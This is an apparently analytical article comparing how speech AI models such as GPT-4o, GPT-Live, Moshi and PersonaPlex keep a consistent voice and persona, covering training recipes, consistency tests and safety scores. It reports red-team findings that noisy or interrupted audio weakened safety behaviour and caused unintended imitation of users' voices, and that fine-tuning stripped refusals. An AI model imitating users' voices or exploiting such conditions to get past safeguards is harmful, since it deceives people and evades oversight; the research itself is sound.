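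Red teamers found anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour weakened with poor audio, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted it. OpenAI linked some of the same conditions to the voice imitation. Unusual input may therefore destabilise both the model's voice and its persona, although OpenAI measured neither effect.

Speaking style got less attention than either. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. The output classifier would presumably allow this, since the speaker is still the right one.

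### GPT-Live

ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until summer 2026 (Willison, *Introducing GPT-Live*, 2026). On 8 July 2026 OpenAI introduced its successor, GPT-Live, in full and mini versions, both full-duplex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

Advanced Voice Mode used to wait for a turn detector, a small separate model, to decide that the user had finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI removed this detector from the audio path. Other parts of ChatGPT still need the conversation divided into turns, so a server works out afterwards who said what.

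If GPT-4o imitated users in 2024 because it ran past the end of its turn, a full-duplex model, which does not work in turns, cannot fail in quite the same way, and imitation should have become rarer. A full-duplex model could still produce the user's side of the conversation in its own output, though, and OpenAI has published no comparison of imitation in the two systems.

GPT-Live launched with nine preset voices, all remastered versions of those already in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has safeguards to prevent the model from imitating a real person's voice, but does not describe them. More general checks run on the user's speech and the model's output throughout a conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Since 31 July, OpenAI has also watermarked supported audio from GPT-Live. The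 watermark helps people identify a recording as synthetic but does not keep the voice constant.

The most relevant new evidence is a remark in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Red teamers tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, beginning with a version that had no safety training. OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas that were "policy-compliant by default". If so, the model itself behaves better than GPT-4o did, in addition to any improvement in the safeguards around it. But OpenAI gives no numbers, and the remark seems to concern testers who tried to make the model impersonate someone. A model that refuses such requests might still imitate a user's voice by accident.

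#### One voice, two models

When a question needs a web search, longer reasoning or tools, GPT-Live passes it to a separate reasoning model (GPT-5.5 at launch), keeps talking in the meantime, and later works the result into the conversation. Delegation greatly expands what the assistant can do. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-Live answered 75.2% of the questions in a test of difficult web searches, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode.

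It also means that the persona has two sources. The voice model conducts the conversation in its own words, while a model with different training supplies the substance of the harder answers. OpenAI states that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. OpenAI also plans to keep replacing the reasoning model with newer ones, so part of the assistant's character, including its judgment, can change while its voice stays the same.

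OpenAI tested the two models together, as users encounter them, so its safety scores do not measure how the voice model would behave alone. The scores also varied with the choice of prompts. In tests about emotional reliance on AI, GPT-Live-1 gave acceptable answers more often than Advanced Voice Mode on synthetic spoken prompts (0.91 against 0.72) but less often on prompts from real users (0.82 against 0.88), although OpenAI says the second difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI built both sets to be difficult, and the real conversations were often longer and more ambiguous, with users who kept trying to steer the model. The refusal scores from 2024 came entirely from synthetic speech, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

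#### Long conversations

The voice could in principle drift during a long call. GPT-Live's context holds 128,000 tokens, including audio. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the system starts a replacement for the running voice engine when a conversation has filled more than 90% of the context. The replacement receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, where available, a summary of older ones. Uberti and Malkani explain that the old engine keeps talking until the new one is ready, so the user should not notice a gap.

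The replacement probably starts with little or none of the earlier audio, so it cannot keep the voice just by continuing from that audio. It presumably gets the voice from the setting that the developer or user chose at the start. The handover may therefore remove any drift that has built up. It also means that a steady voice over a very long call is partly due to the surrounding system. OpenAI mentions better conversational quality in long sessions but does not report speaker similarity before and after a handover.

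### What developers and users can change

OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) lists the main controls. Developers can set the tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, choose from a wider range of voices, and pick the reasoning model behind the conversation, including one from another company. Customers who wanted a custom voice had to apply to the sales department.

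The documentation now lists 21 additional voices in seven languages. Developers choose the voice when a session starts and cannot change it during that session, but they can add instructions at any time to change the assistant's behaviour, including its style and persona. The voice is thus the most firmly fixed part of the assistant's identity. However, this restriction is a rule of the interface and would be needed whether or not the model could keep to one voice by itself.

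OpenAI now offers two ways to make a new voice. All developers can describe one in words, such as a calm adult voice with a mid-range pitch, and save the result for later sessions. OpenAI forbids children's voices and descriptions that ask to imitate a named person. Eligible customers can instead supply a recording of 10 to 60 seconds. The speaker must also record a set sentence of consent, and the system rejects the sample if the two voices do not match.

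Custom voices show that imitation is still part of the product. OpenAI says the model will try to replicate the voice sample, and warns that it copies tone, cadence, energy, pauses and habits along with the voice. OpenAI restricts who may use custom voices and whose voices they may copy. How the sample reaches GPT-Live is not public, so the model may or may not use a voice prompt as GPT-4o did. But at least one OpenAI model or component can still take on an unfamiliar voice from under a minute of speech.

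OpenAI's instructions for custom voices also suggest that a saved voice does not fully determine the speaking style. For a voice made from a description, OpenAI advises developers to repeat the description in the session's instructions. For a voice made from a recording, it advises them to name the accent there, such as British or Irish English, which there would be little need to do if the saved voice reliably carried the accent.

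ChatGPT users have fewer options. GPT-Live-1.1 has powered voice conversations for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October 2026, and OpenAI released it to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists the nine original voices and 15 newer ones, most of them for particular languages. Each original voice has a short character sketch, such as "Composed and direct" for Cove, so choosing a voice is partly choosing a style. Users can ask for a different tone or pace during a conversation, but ChatGPT's preset personalities for text do not apply to GPT-Live. Advanced Voice Mode is due to close on 11 December 2026.

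### What OpenAI has not disclosed

When GPT-Live launched, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* listed what OpenAI had not disclosed, including the model's parameter count, architecture details, training data and latency measurements. OpenAI has since published a price and a knowledge cutoff of 31 July 2025 on its developer page *GPT-Live 1*.

OpenAI has not published the details that matter most for the assistant's identity. It has not said how often GPT-4o left its preset voice before the classifier intervened, or how often GPT-Live does. It is unclear whether a version of the 2024 classifier still checks GPT-Live's speech, and the new system card has no precision or recall figures for voice matching. OpenAI has also not explained whether GPT-Live receives the user's speech and its own on separate streams, which would affect how easily it could confuse the two. Some of this secrecy is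 understandable, since details of a safeguard can help people get around it, but the rate of voice changes would reveal little. Kyutai published a consistency test for Moshi, which it trained to speak in one actor's voice, but OpenAI has released nothing comparable for GPT-4o or GPT-Live.

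## Moshi, trained to speak in one actor's voice

Kyutai published Moshi's training recipe in 2024, together with a test of whether the model keeps its voice, so the origin of Moshi's voice is easier to trace than that of GPT-4o. According to the *Model Card for Moshi*, Kyutai trained the model to produce only one voice, to avoid impersonation. Moshi needs no voice prompt, and no classifier compares its output with a target voice, so its voice comes entirely from its training and from the conversation so far.

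### The parallel streams

For each 80-millisecond frame of a conversation, Moshi handles 17 tokens. One text token and eight audio codes represent its own speech, and eight more audio codes represent the user's. During training, Moshi learns to predict all 17. In a live conversation, the software keeps the nine predictions for Moshi's side and replaces the eight for the user's side with the codes of what the user actually said.

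Moshi's stream and the user's stream both run all the time. While the user talks, Moshi's stream contains codes that decode to near-silence. GPT-4o may have run past the end of its turn, but Moshi cannot, because nothing marks where a turn ends.

The text stream contains only the words that Moshi speaks. Moshi receives the user's speech only as sound, without a transcript. Speech has far fewer text tokens than frames, so padding fills about 65% of the text positions in English conversation. A special token comes just before each new word, and developers can make Moshi start talking immediately by forcing that token. Within a frame, the model chooses the text token first and the mainly phonetic code second. The acoustic codes, which carry most of the voice, follow one frame later, so Moshi chooses each word slightly before the sound of the voice that says it. Défossez and colleagues found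 that the text stream nearly tripled Moshi's accuracy on spoken questions, from 21.0% to 62.3% on one test.

Because Moshi also learns to predict the user's stream, the same network is still learning to produce other people's voices in the last stage of training. Défossez and colleagues use this ability to generate both sides of simulated conversations. The training that gave Moshi its own voice therefore only had to keep other voices out of Moshi's stream, without removing them from the network.

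### From any speaker to "Moshi"

Kyutai began with Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and then trained it on audio in four stages.

| Stage | Recordings | Speaker in the main stream | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 million hours, mostly in English | Everyone at once | 1,000,000 |
| Separated speakers | The same collection, split by speaker | One speaker, chosen at random | 100,000 |
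| Phone calls | 2,000 hours | One of the two callers, chosen at random | 10,000 |
| Assistant dialogues | Over 20,000 hours of synthetic speech | Moshi, always in the same voice | 30,000 |

In pretraining, a single audio stream contained all the speakers in a recording, and the text stream contained all their words. This produced a base model much like Hertz-dev.

For the second stage, Kyutai used a program to work out who was speaking when, then picked one speaker at random as the main speaker and moved all other sound into the second stream. The text stream now covered only the main speaker. This separation was artificial, since the two streams never overlapped and an inactive speaker's stream was perfectly silent. Kyutai therefore went on to train Moshi on the Fisher collection of phone calls between randomly paired people, which records each caller on a separate channel. Moshi could learn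 from these calls how people interrupt and talk over each other.

Up to this point the main speaker could be anyone, and the model had to infer the voice from what the main stream already contained, as a base model does. Unlike a single-stream model, it could also learn that a voice in the second stream was evidence against the same voice in the main one, because the two streams nearly always held different people. If Moshi learned this, a user's speech should not make Moshi sound more like the user.

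The main speaker became "Moshi" only in the fourth stage of training. Kyutai used a fine-tuned version of Helium to write scripts and a speech synthesiser, trained on 170 hours of recorded conversation, to turn them into audio. The synthesiser used one actor's voice for all of Moshi's lines. The actor had recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles. For the user's lines, the synthesiser used a new, randomly chosen voice in each dialogue.

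This stage was small, with no more than about 1% as much audio as pretraining, counting repeats in both. At 2.7 hours of audio per step, its 30,000 steps come to 81,000 hours, or about four passes through the synthetic dialogues. The voice also had little weight in the training objective. Half the weight went to the text token and half to the audio codes of both speakers, with a weight of 100 for each of the two phonetic codes and 1 for each of the 14 acoustic codes. Moshi's own seven acoustic codes therefore received 7/214 of the audio half, or 1.6% of the total. A voice that never varies is presumably easy to learn, even from such a weak signal.

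Kyutai used the actor's voice for its online demonstration. The two versions that Défossez and colleagues released for download, Moshiko and Moshika, use a male and a female synthetic voice instead, so the training method evidently does not depend on one particular voice.

### What the dialogues taught about style and persona

Moshi's persona came from the same synthetic dialogues as its voice. Some scripts used paragraphs about Moshi and Kyutai to give the model information about itself. In others, Moshi refused unethical requests or corrected false assumptions, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Beijing.

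In many scripts, Moshi had to act, for example as a relieved astronaut back on the moon or an annoyed detective who could not stand small talk. Défossez and colleagues list 92 styles, from whispering and sarcastic to pirate and drill sergeant. Across the dialogues, Moshi's voice was always the same, but its style changed on request and its persona was replaced by a character whenever the user proposed one. This suggests that Moshi's voice would be much more stable than its persona.

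Défossez and colleagues did not test how well the persona lasts through a conversation. Their closest test was ALERT, a safety benchmark, which they scored on the model's text. Moshi got 83.05, compared with 99.18 for GPT-4 and 62.13 for Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned text model. The score measures how often Moshi's answers were safe, which is weak evidence of whether it remained the same character.

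Kyutai also prepared Moshi for poor audio. In the final stage it changed the user's volume in half of the examples and added noise to 30% of them, sometimes alternating the noise with silences of up to 30 seconds. In another 30% it added reverberation and a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's own voice, as if the user's microphone had picked up the loudspeaker. Background noise is one of the conditions OpenAI linked to GPT-4o's imitation of users, so Moshi's training covered at least some of the input most likely to cause a lapse.

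### The consistency test

To test whether Moshi would adopt the user's voice, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They used WavLM, a speaker verification model, to compute a speaker embedding for each of Moshi's segments, and compared it with the embeddings of Moshi's first segment in that conversation and the other speaker's first segment. They excluded segments that began in the first 15 seconds to keep Moshi's first segment out of the results.

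The voice was closer to Moshi's reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and to the other speaker's in the remaining 133 (1.3%). The researchers also grouped segments by start time.

| Start of segment | Segments | Closer to Moshi's reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 seconds | 2,034 | 98.4% |
| 25–30 seconds | 2,006 | 99.2% |
| 30–35 seconds | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| 35–40 seconds | 2,019 | 99.2% |
| 40–45 seconds | 1,994 | 99.3% |

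The share does not decline, and Défossez and colleagues conclude that there is no drift. They also conclude that using one consistent voice during instruction tuning is enough to make the voice robust. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that this guarantees "almost surely" that Moshi does not use another voice.

The grouped figures, however, cover only 10,051 of the 10,382 segments and, judging from the percentages, about 97 of the 133 mismatches. If both counts come from the same set of segments, the remaining 331 segments contain about 36 mismatches, a rate of 11%. These segments must have begun either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds, but the paper does not give their start times. If they began early, Moshi's voice may be less settled at that point, or the references may be poor. If they began late, the voice may start to drift at about 45 seconds, where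 the published figures stop.

### How often a conversation would contain a mismatch

A rate of 1.3% sounds low, but a conversation has many segments. If each segment has an independent 1.3% chance of a mismatch, the chance of at least one in 50 segments is

1 − (1 − 0.013)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of such conversations would contain at least one segment closer to the other speaker's voice. For conversations of ten segments, the figure would be 12%.

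But mismatches are probably not independent. If the user's voice resembles Moshi's, many segments of the same conversation may be mismatches. In the extreme case, where every conversation contains either only mismatches or none, 1.3% of conversations would be affected. The real figure is probably between 1.3% and the estimate that assumes independence. The published counts cannot narrow this range because they do not show how the 133 mismatches were spread over conversations.

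Some of the 133 may also be errors by the verification model. A very short segment gives it little audio to compare, and a whisper or a pirate voice might not match a reference in ordinary speech. A simple control would be to run the same test on the Fisher phone calls, where each channel normally has one speaker throughout. Almost all mismatches there would be verification errors, and only a higher rate in Moshi's conversations would be evidence that Moshi's voice had changed. Défossez and colleagues report no such baseline. I think 1.3% is a rough upper estimate of how often Moshi moved most of the way to the other speaker's voice, at least in the conditions they tested.

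### Whether a consistent training voice is enough

The choice of reference is a bigger problem for the conclusion than the error rate. The test compares each of Moshi's segments with Moshi's own first segment, not with a recording of the actor. If Moshi began a conversation in a stranger's voice and kept it, every later segment would count as a success. The test therefore measures whether the voice stays the same within a conversation, and base models such as AudioLM already keep a voice consistent quite well.

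To show that the consistent training voice is responsible, the researchers would need to run the same test on the version of Moshi from before the fourth stage, when its main speaker could still be anyone. If that version also scored about 98%, the consistent voice would not explain the result. It would still explain why Moshi sounds the same across conversations, but testing that would require comparing voices from different conversations, preferably with the actor's recordings as the reference.

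The test also has only two outcomes, so a segment in a third person's voice, unlike either reference, is still matched to whichever is closer. If both matches were equally likely, about half of such lapses would count as successes, and lapses into other voices could have affected at most about 2.6% of segments. The test would therefore probably have detected frequent lapses. It is less sensitive to partial changes. If Moshi's voice moved a third of the way towards the user's and stayed there, the score could still be perfect. Publishing the similarity values, and not only which was larger, would have revealed such a shift.

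The results also cover a short time span. Moshi's context holds about four minutes, but the grouped results include only segments that began before 45 seconds. They stop well before the start of the conversation drops out of the context and the model can no longer refer to its own first words. Défossez and colleagues followed the sound for longer, about 80 seconds, when they tested compressed versions of Moshi. In versions with three-bit weights, faults became more common as the recording went on. The researchers were looking for noise, gibberish and repetition, though, and did not check who seemed to be speaking.

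Finally, nobody in the test tried to make Moshi change its voice. The other speaker was synthetic, and the paper mentions no noise, shouting, long silences or requests to imitate someone. Moshi was trained on audio with noise and silence and might handle them well, but the test does not show whether it does.

A more demanding test would put a stranger's voice into Moshi's own stream and check whether Moshi continues in that voice or returns to its own. Défossez and colleagues had most of the setup for this in a separate evaluation. They gave Moshi ten seconds of real phone calls and had it continue both sides, but scored only the language and the timing of turns.

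For now, the 2024 results are good evidence that Moshi rarely starts speaking in an ordinary user's voice within the first minute. The separate streams may contribute to this as much as the constant voice does.

### What further training can change

Further fine-tuning could probably override Moshi's trained voice. Défossez and colleagues warn that it could override another effect of fine-tuning, which stopped the model from reciting a training recording. After pretraining on data that still contained duplicates, the model was given the first three seconds of its most common training recording and reproduced the rest in 98.4% of attempts at a typical sampling setting. After fine-tuning for conversation, it did so in none of 1,000 generations. Kyutai (2025) later released code for changing Moshi's voice, tone and personality, with an example that used only 20 hours of recordings, and Nvidia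 retrained Moshi to make PersonaPlex.

Kyutai itself later trained Moshi to prefer better replies, using more than 150,000 pairs of better and worse replies made from real users' conversations with the model (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*). Its accuracy on questions rose by an average of 3.1%, and its results on safety tests by 6.9%. In the paper's example, when a user asks how to break into a house, the earlier model offers tips and the new one declines to help. So this training changed which requests the persona refuses.

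Wu and colleagues also had to decide whether to train on the sound. The probability of a reply can be written as

π(T, A | x, A′) = π(T | x, A, A′) · π(A | x, T, A′)

where x is the conversation so far, T is Moshi's text, A is Moshi's audio and A′ is the user's audio. This is the paper's own decomposition. Strictly, the first factor should not depend on A, but the practical point is that the text and the audio have separate terms. Early experiments with both terms were unstable and gave poor results, so Wu and colleagues used only the text term.

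### Reinforcement learning in 2026

*Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Moshi's timing. For each short clip of a real conversation, the model generated several responses. A program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Training rewarded Moshi for staying silent while the user paused, replying promptly, making small sounds of attention such as "yeah" at suitable moments, and responding quickly when interrupted. A language model also rated transcripts of the replies, so that Moshi would not become incoherent as it got quicker.

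They trained one version on the Fisher phone calls and another on Seamless Interaction, a collection of conversations between actors and between ordinary people.

| Measure | Original Moshi | Trained on Fisher | Trained on Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks during a user's pause (synthetic clips) | 44.5% | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Takes its turn after the user finishes | 73.9% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.46 s | 0.41 s |
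| Safety task, rated by a language model | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |
| Predicted speech quality | 2.56 | 2.58 | 2.64 |

The improvements in timing are large. They concern Moshi's manner of conversation, which is closer to speaking style than to voice or persona.

Ohashi and colleagues did not measure speaker similarity. They measured speech quality with UTMOSv2, which predicts how listeners would rate the sound, so an equally clear recording of another speaker could score just as well. There is reason to expect that the voice stayed the same. Like Wu and colleagues, they trained only on the probabilities of text tokens. In Moshi's original design, the large network's output determines the text token directly, and the small network then produces the audio codes, so training on text alone should leave the small network's weights unchanged. But the small network depends on the large network's output,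 which does change, so the voice could still have shifted.

Ohashi and colleagues did not test the persona as a whole, though their safety task covers part of it. Both versions of Moshi improved on that task. PersonaPlex's safety score fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher, but did not fall after training on Seamless. In one example, the Fisher-trained model responded to a harmful request with fragments such as "Yeah". The original PersonaPlex had not refused the request either, but it had kept up a structured conversation. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that the friendly, casual style of Fisher's phone calls had overridden more cautious behaviour. If they are right, training intended to improve timing can also change how an assistant responds to harmful requests, and checking only the voice would not reveal the change.

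Moshika's weights are public from both before and after the reinforcement learning on Seamless, so anyone could repeat the 2024 voice test on the two versions. This time, the test could use a fixed recording of Moshika's voice as the reference and conversations longer than the model's context.

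## PersonaPlex, which takes its voice and role from a prompt

NVIDIA released PersonaPlex in January 2026. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *PersonaPlex*, the company started from Moshiko, the male-voiced version of Moshi. It then trained the model further so that a prompt at the start of each conversation sets both the voice and the role. This makes PersonaPlex a test of whether a trained voice survives further training.

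### A prompt in two parts

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) keeps Moshi's architecture and puts the prompt into the model's existing streams. In the first part of the prompt, a short recording of the desired voice fills the agent's audio stream, while the agent's text stream contains only padding. In the second part, a description of the role fills the text stream, while the agent's audio is silent. The user's stream carries a 440-hertz tone throughout the prompt, and delimiters mark where the prompt ends and the conversation begins.

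The description enters at one text token per 80-millisecond frame, so a role of 100 tokens takes up as much context as eight seconds of conversation. *DyaPlex* (Nagano, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which added body movement to PersonaPlex, used voice recordings of about ten seconds, or 125 frames. Roy and colleagues found that the order of the voice recording and the description did not affect performance. They put the voice first so that the software can process a standard voice in advance.

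The voice part works much like a prompt to a base model. The recording takes the place of the agent's own earlier speech, so keeping the agent's voice consistent means using the recorded one. Moshi was trained to do something similar before its final training stage, when its main speaker could be anyone.

### Synthetic conversations and six hours of training

NVIDIA needed conversations with matching voice samples and role descriptions, so it generated them. It used language models to pick a type of business, such as a bank or a restaurant, and a situation, such as a refund, and then write a dialogue and the role description the agent would need for it. This produced 105,410 customer-service dialogues (1,840 hours of speech). In another 39,322 dialogues (410 hours), the agent answered general questions, always in the role of a wise and friendly teacher.

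Speech synthesisers turned the scripts into audio, cloning both speakers' voices from a pool of 26,296 recordings. Roy and colleagues reserved 2,630 recordings for testing, almost exactly a tenth of the pool, so the model probably trained on about 23,700.

Training took six hours on eight A100 processors and ran for 24,576 steps of 32 examples each. If each example was one dialogue, the model went through the data about five times and processed about 12,000 hours of audio. The stage that gave Moshi its single voice ran for a similar number of steps (30,000) but processed 81,000 hours.

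### How well the model follows the prompt

To test the voice, Roy and colleagues prompted the model with the reserved recordings and had it answer questions from the benchmark Full-Duplex-Bench. They then used WavLM to compare the model's speech with each prompt. Speaker similarity averaged 0.57, compared with 0.10 for Moshi. Three other systems with fixed voices scored between 0.00 and 0.07, roughly what to expect from a model that ignores the prompt. They do not report a score for pairs of real recordings of the same person, so it is unclear how close 0.57 comes to a perfect copy.

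The PersonaPlex paper tests the role prompt with a new benchmark of 50 customer-service roles and seven questions for each. In one role, the agent is Brody Murphy of the insurer National Health Coverage. The user asks which insurer this is, reads out a Social Security number with one wrong digit, and wants cover to begin that afternoon, although enrolment takes 48 hours. GPT-4o scored the replies, giving PersonaPlex an average of 4.48, Moshi 1.75, and Google's Gemini Live, the best system, 4.73.

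The gap between 1.75 and 4.48 probably overstates how much role-keeping improved. Moshi never learned to read a role description, so it had little chance of naming the right insurer. PersonaPlex also became much better at answering general questions, which require no special role.

Roy and colleagues repeated the training with less data:

| Share of the training data | Similarity to the prompted voice | Role adherence | Answers to general questions |
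|---|---|---|---|
| None (Moshi) | 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 4.20 | 4.44 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 4.24 | 4.52 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 4.48 | 4.21 |

Training on a quarter of the data, about 560 hours, produced 94% of the gain in similarity and 90% of the gain in role adherence.

The released model has a similarity of 0.65. For this version, NVIDIA added 1,217 hours of real phone calls from the Fisher collection, with role descriptions that a language model wrote afterwards. It also replaced the real voices in the synthetic dialogues with artificial ones, and used one synthesiser, Chatterbox, for all of them. Roy and colleagues credit Chatterbox for the higher similarity, because it keeps a speaker's voice more consistent. If they are right, the quality of the cloned voices in the earlier model's training data limited it more than their quantity did.

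The role score comes from single questions, and PersonaPlex does less well in longer tests. In *SteerablePlex*, Zheng, Züfle and colleagues (2026) gave several models 200 scripted scenarios, each with four goals to complete in order during a two-minute call. PersonaPlex had the most natural conversations but completed the fewest goals. In *CharDuplex*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested role-play over several turns. PersonaPlex scored 0.750 for following role-playing instructions, which include staying in character, but only 0.552 for consistency with the character's personality and 0.578 for consistency with what the character should know. Their own model, trained specifically for role-play, scored 0.738 for personality and 0.781 for knowledge.

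### Did the training uncover an ability or teach it?

Moshi may already have been able to imitate other voices, an ability hidden by its training in a single voice. NVIDIA used only 2,250 hours of training data, compared with 7 million hours of speech in Moshi's pretraining, and a quarter of the 2,250 hours worked nearly as well as all of them. This would fit the view that post-training sets a default speaker without removing the others.

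On the other reading, NVIDIA taught the ability from scratch. Over 20,000 voice samples is a lot of material for learning voice cloning. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also learn to follow a voice setting without any speech pretraining. Its model was a small text model that was trained on about 2,000 hours of synthetic conversation. The model's similarity to the requested voice was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when the speaker embedding that specified the voice was left out. (The 0.54 is not comparable with PersonaPlex's scores because it comes from a different verification model.) However, F-Actor only had to reproduce 52 voices from its training data, which is much easier than copying an unfamiliar voice.

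Moshi's score of 0.10 fits both readings, so it is not evidence that the ability was absent. Kyutai did not build Moshi to take a voice prompt and trained it to keep to one voice. It would score near the floor whether it could not imitate other voices or could but had learned not to. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the same point about fine-tuning in general, that a latent ability and an absent one can be indistinguishable in a model's behaviour before training. Roy and colleagues also do not say whether Moshi received the recordings in this test or, if it did, in which stream.

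The speed of learning is better evidence, but still weak. Similarity may have levelled off at 0.57 because the cloned voices in the training data were imperfect, in which case a quarter of the data could be enough even for a model learning from scratch. That quarter also probably included most of the voices. If NVIDIA assigned voices and removed dialogues at random, the remaining 36,000 or so dialogues would still have used about 78% of the training voices for the agent.

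NVIDIA's interpretation falls between the two readings. Roy, Raiman and colleagues write on the project page, *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, that fine-tuning seems to retain Moshi's conversational skills while "adding the ability to guide the behavior using a prompt". Something similar may be true of the voice. Moshi had also learned to predict its users' speech, so the network could probably already produce many voices and only had to learn to use the prompted one in the agent's stream.

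It is harder to tell where PersonaPlex's ability to play a role comes from. In one demonstration, it plays an astronaut called Alex whose reactor is melting down on the way to Mars, although NVIDIA's training data contained nothing about reactor physics. Roy and colleagues suspect that the ability to handle such unfamiliar scenarios comes from the pretraining of Helium, the text model inside Moshi. It could also come from the role-play in Moshi's own training dialogues, which included an astronaut.

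### A control experiment

An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the number of voices. Researchers could train Moshi with NVIDIA's prompt format on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 voices, keeping the number of hours the same, and then test each version on voices left out of this training. Ten voices are too few to teach a network how people in general sound, so if the ten-voice version copied new voices well, most of the ability must have come from Moshi's earlier training.

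If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned only to pick the nearest of its ten voices. The experiment therefore also needs to start from a model like Moshi whose pretraining recordings were all converted to a single voice. This model would process language and audio tokens as well as Moshi does but would have no training on other speakers. The first reading would be more likely if it needed far more voices than Moshi to reach the same similarity, and the second if both models learned equally fast. A text model would be a poor substitute because it would have to learn speech as well as imitation.

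The comparison could also use the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, called excess description length:

EDL = Σ<sub>i</sub> [ℓ(θ<sub>i−1</sub>; x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) − L<sub>test</sub>(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's prediction error on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbed from the training data. If Moshi became a good imitator after absorbing much less information about voices than the single-voice model, Moshi probably had the ability already. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a new format can by itself cause a rapid early improvement. PersonaPlex's tone and delimiters are a new format, so both models should first learn them with a single voice.

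Training the single-voice model at Moshi's scale would take a lot of compute, though a smaller one might be enough. The first half of the experiment needs little compute, because Moshi's weights are public and NVIDIA's whole training run took only 48 processor-hours.

### Voice and role as separate settings

Moshi's voice and persona came from the same dialogues, but NVIDIA deliberately separated the two in its training data. The friendly teacher speaks in thousands of voices, and the prompt can pair any voice recording with any role description, so the same voice can belong to a bank clerk in one call and an astronaut in the next.

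PersonaPlex therefore has hardly any assistant identity of the kind Moshi has. Its weights give it a general ability to take on an identity, and the prompt determines which one. Unlike GPT-4o, which may use its voice sample only as a label, PersonaPlex must at least partly copy the voice in its sample, because NVIDIA tested it on recordings kept out of training.

No part of the prompt controls speaking style alone. According to NVIDIA, the recording sets the style along with the voice, and one demonstration uses it to control the accent. The description can also affect style, since the astronaut sounds stressed and urgent. Asking for a different style later is much less reliable. *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken requests for a particular tone, persona, accent or pace, and PersonaPlex's delivery met all the criteria in only 16.4% of cases, compared with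 20.6% for Moshi and 65.1% for the paper's own model. PersonaPlex's low score could mean that it keeps to its own style or that it cannot produce the requested one, so it is not evidence of a stable identity.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the voice and role settings are independent. In ordinary recordings, a speaker's voice is related to what they talk about and how, so a child's voice might make the model less competent as a bank clerk. Roy and colleagues measured voice and role on different benchmarks. A better test would combine, say, 20 voices with 20 roles and check whether the role score depends on the voice and whether voice similarity depends on the role.

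The training also weakened Moshi's refusal of harmful requests, a part of its persona that NVIDIA had no apparent reason to remove. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Tyagi and colleagues report a safety score of 5.3 for PersonaPlex and 68.2 for Moshi. *CharDuplex* reports refusal rates of 12.5% for PersonaPlex and 44.2% for Moshi. The figures differ considerably, but both show a large drop. On the safety tasks of another benchmark, Tyagi and colleagues found almost no difference between the two models (2.66 and 2.68), so the loss may be confined to openly harmful requests. The cause is uncertain, but Roy and colleagues do not mention any such refusals in their training data, and training without them may have weakened the behavior.

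Six hours of training by NVIDIA removed Moshi's single voice and most of its refusals. The loss of the voice is weak evidence of how fragile a trained identity is, because NVIDIA meant to replace it and used nearly as many training steps as Kyutai had used to establish it. The loss of the refusals is better evidence, because it seems to have been a side effect.

An identity that depends on a prompt may also be lost during a conversation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) notes that PersonaPlex's context fills up after four minutes and then drops its oldest entries, which presumably include the recording and the role description.

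## NemotronLabs VoiceChat and how long a prompted voice lasts

NVIDIA released another full-duplex model, NemotronLabs VoiceChat, in July 2026 and published a report on it in September. Like PersonaPlex, it takes its voice from a prompt, but it uses a separate speech decoder to produce that voice. NVIDIA tested the decoder over several turns, both with speakers from its training data and with speakers introduced only by a prompt.

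### A decoder that runs through the whole conversation

NVIDIA's model card, *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* (2026), says the system has 11 billion parameters and is for research use only. NVIDIA's September report, *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), describes how it works. An encoder turns each 80-millisecond frame of the user's speech into a vector. A language model reads these vectors and predicts one text token per frame, which is part of a word when the assistant is talking and padding when it is not. The decoder, VoiceChat-TTS, turns these tokens into sound.

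VoiceChat-TTS runs for the whole conversation instead of starting afresh with each reply, as an ordinary synthesiser does. It generates silence whenever the text stream contains padding. Its earlier speech and silences therefore stay in its context.

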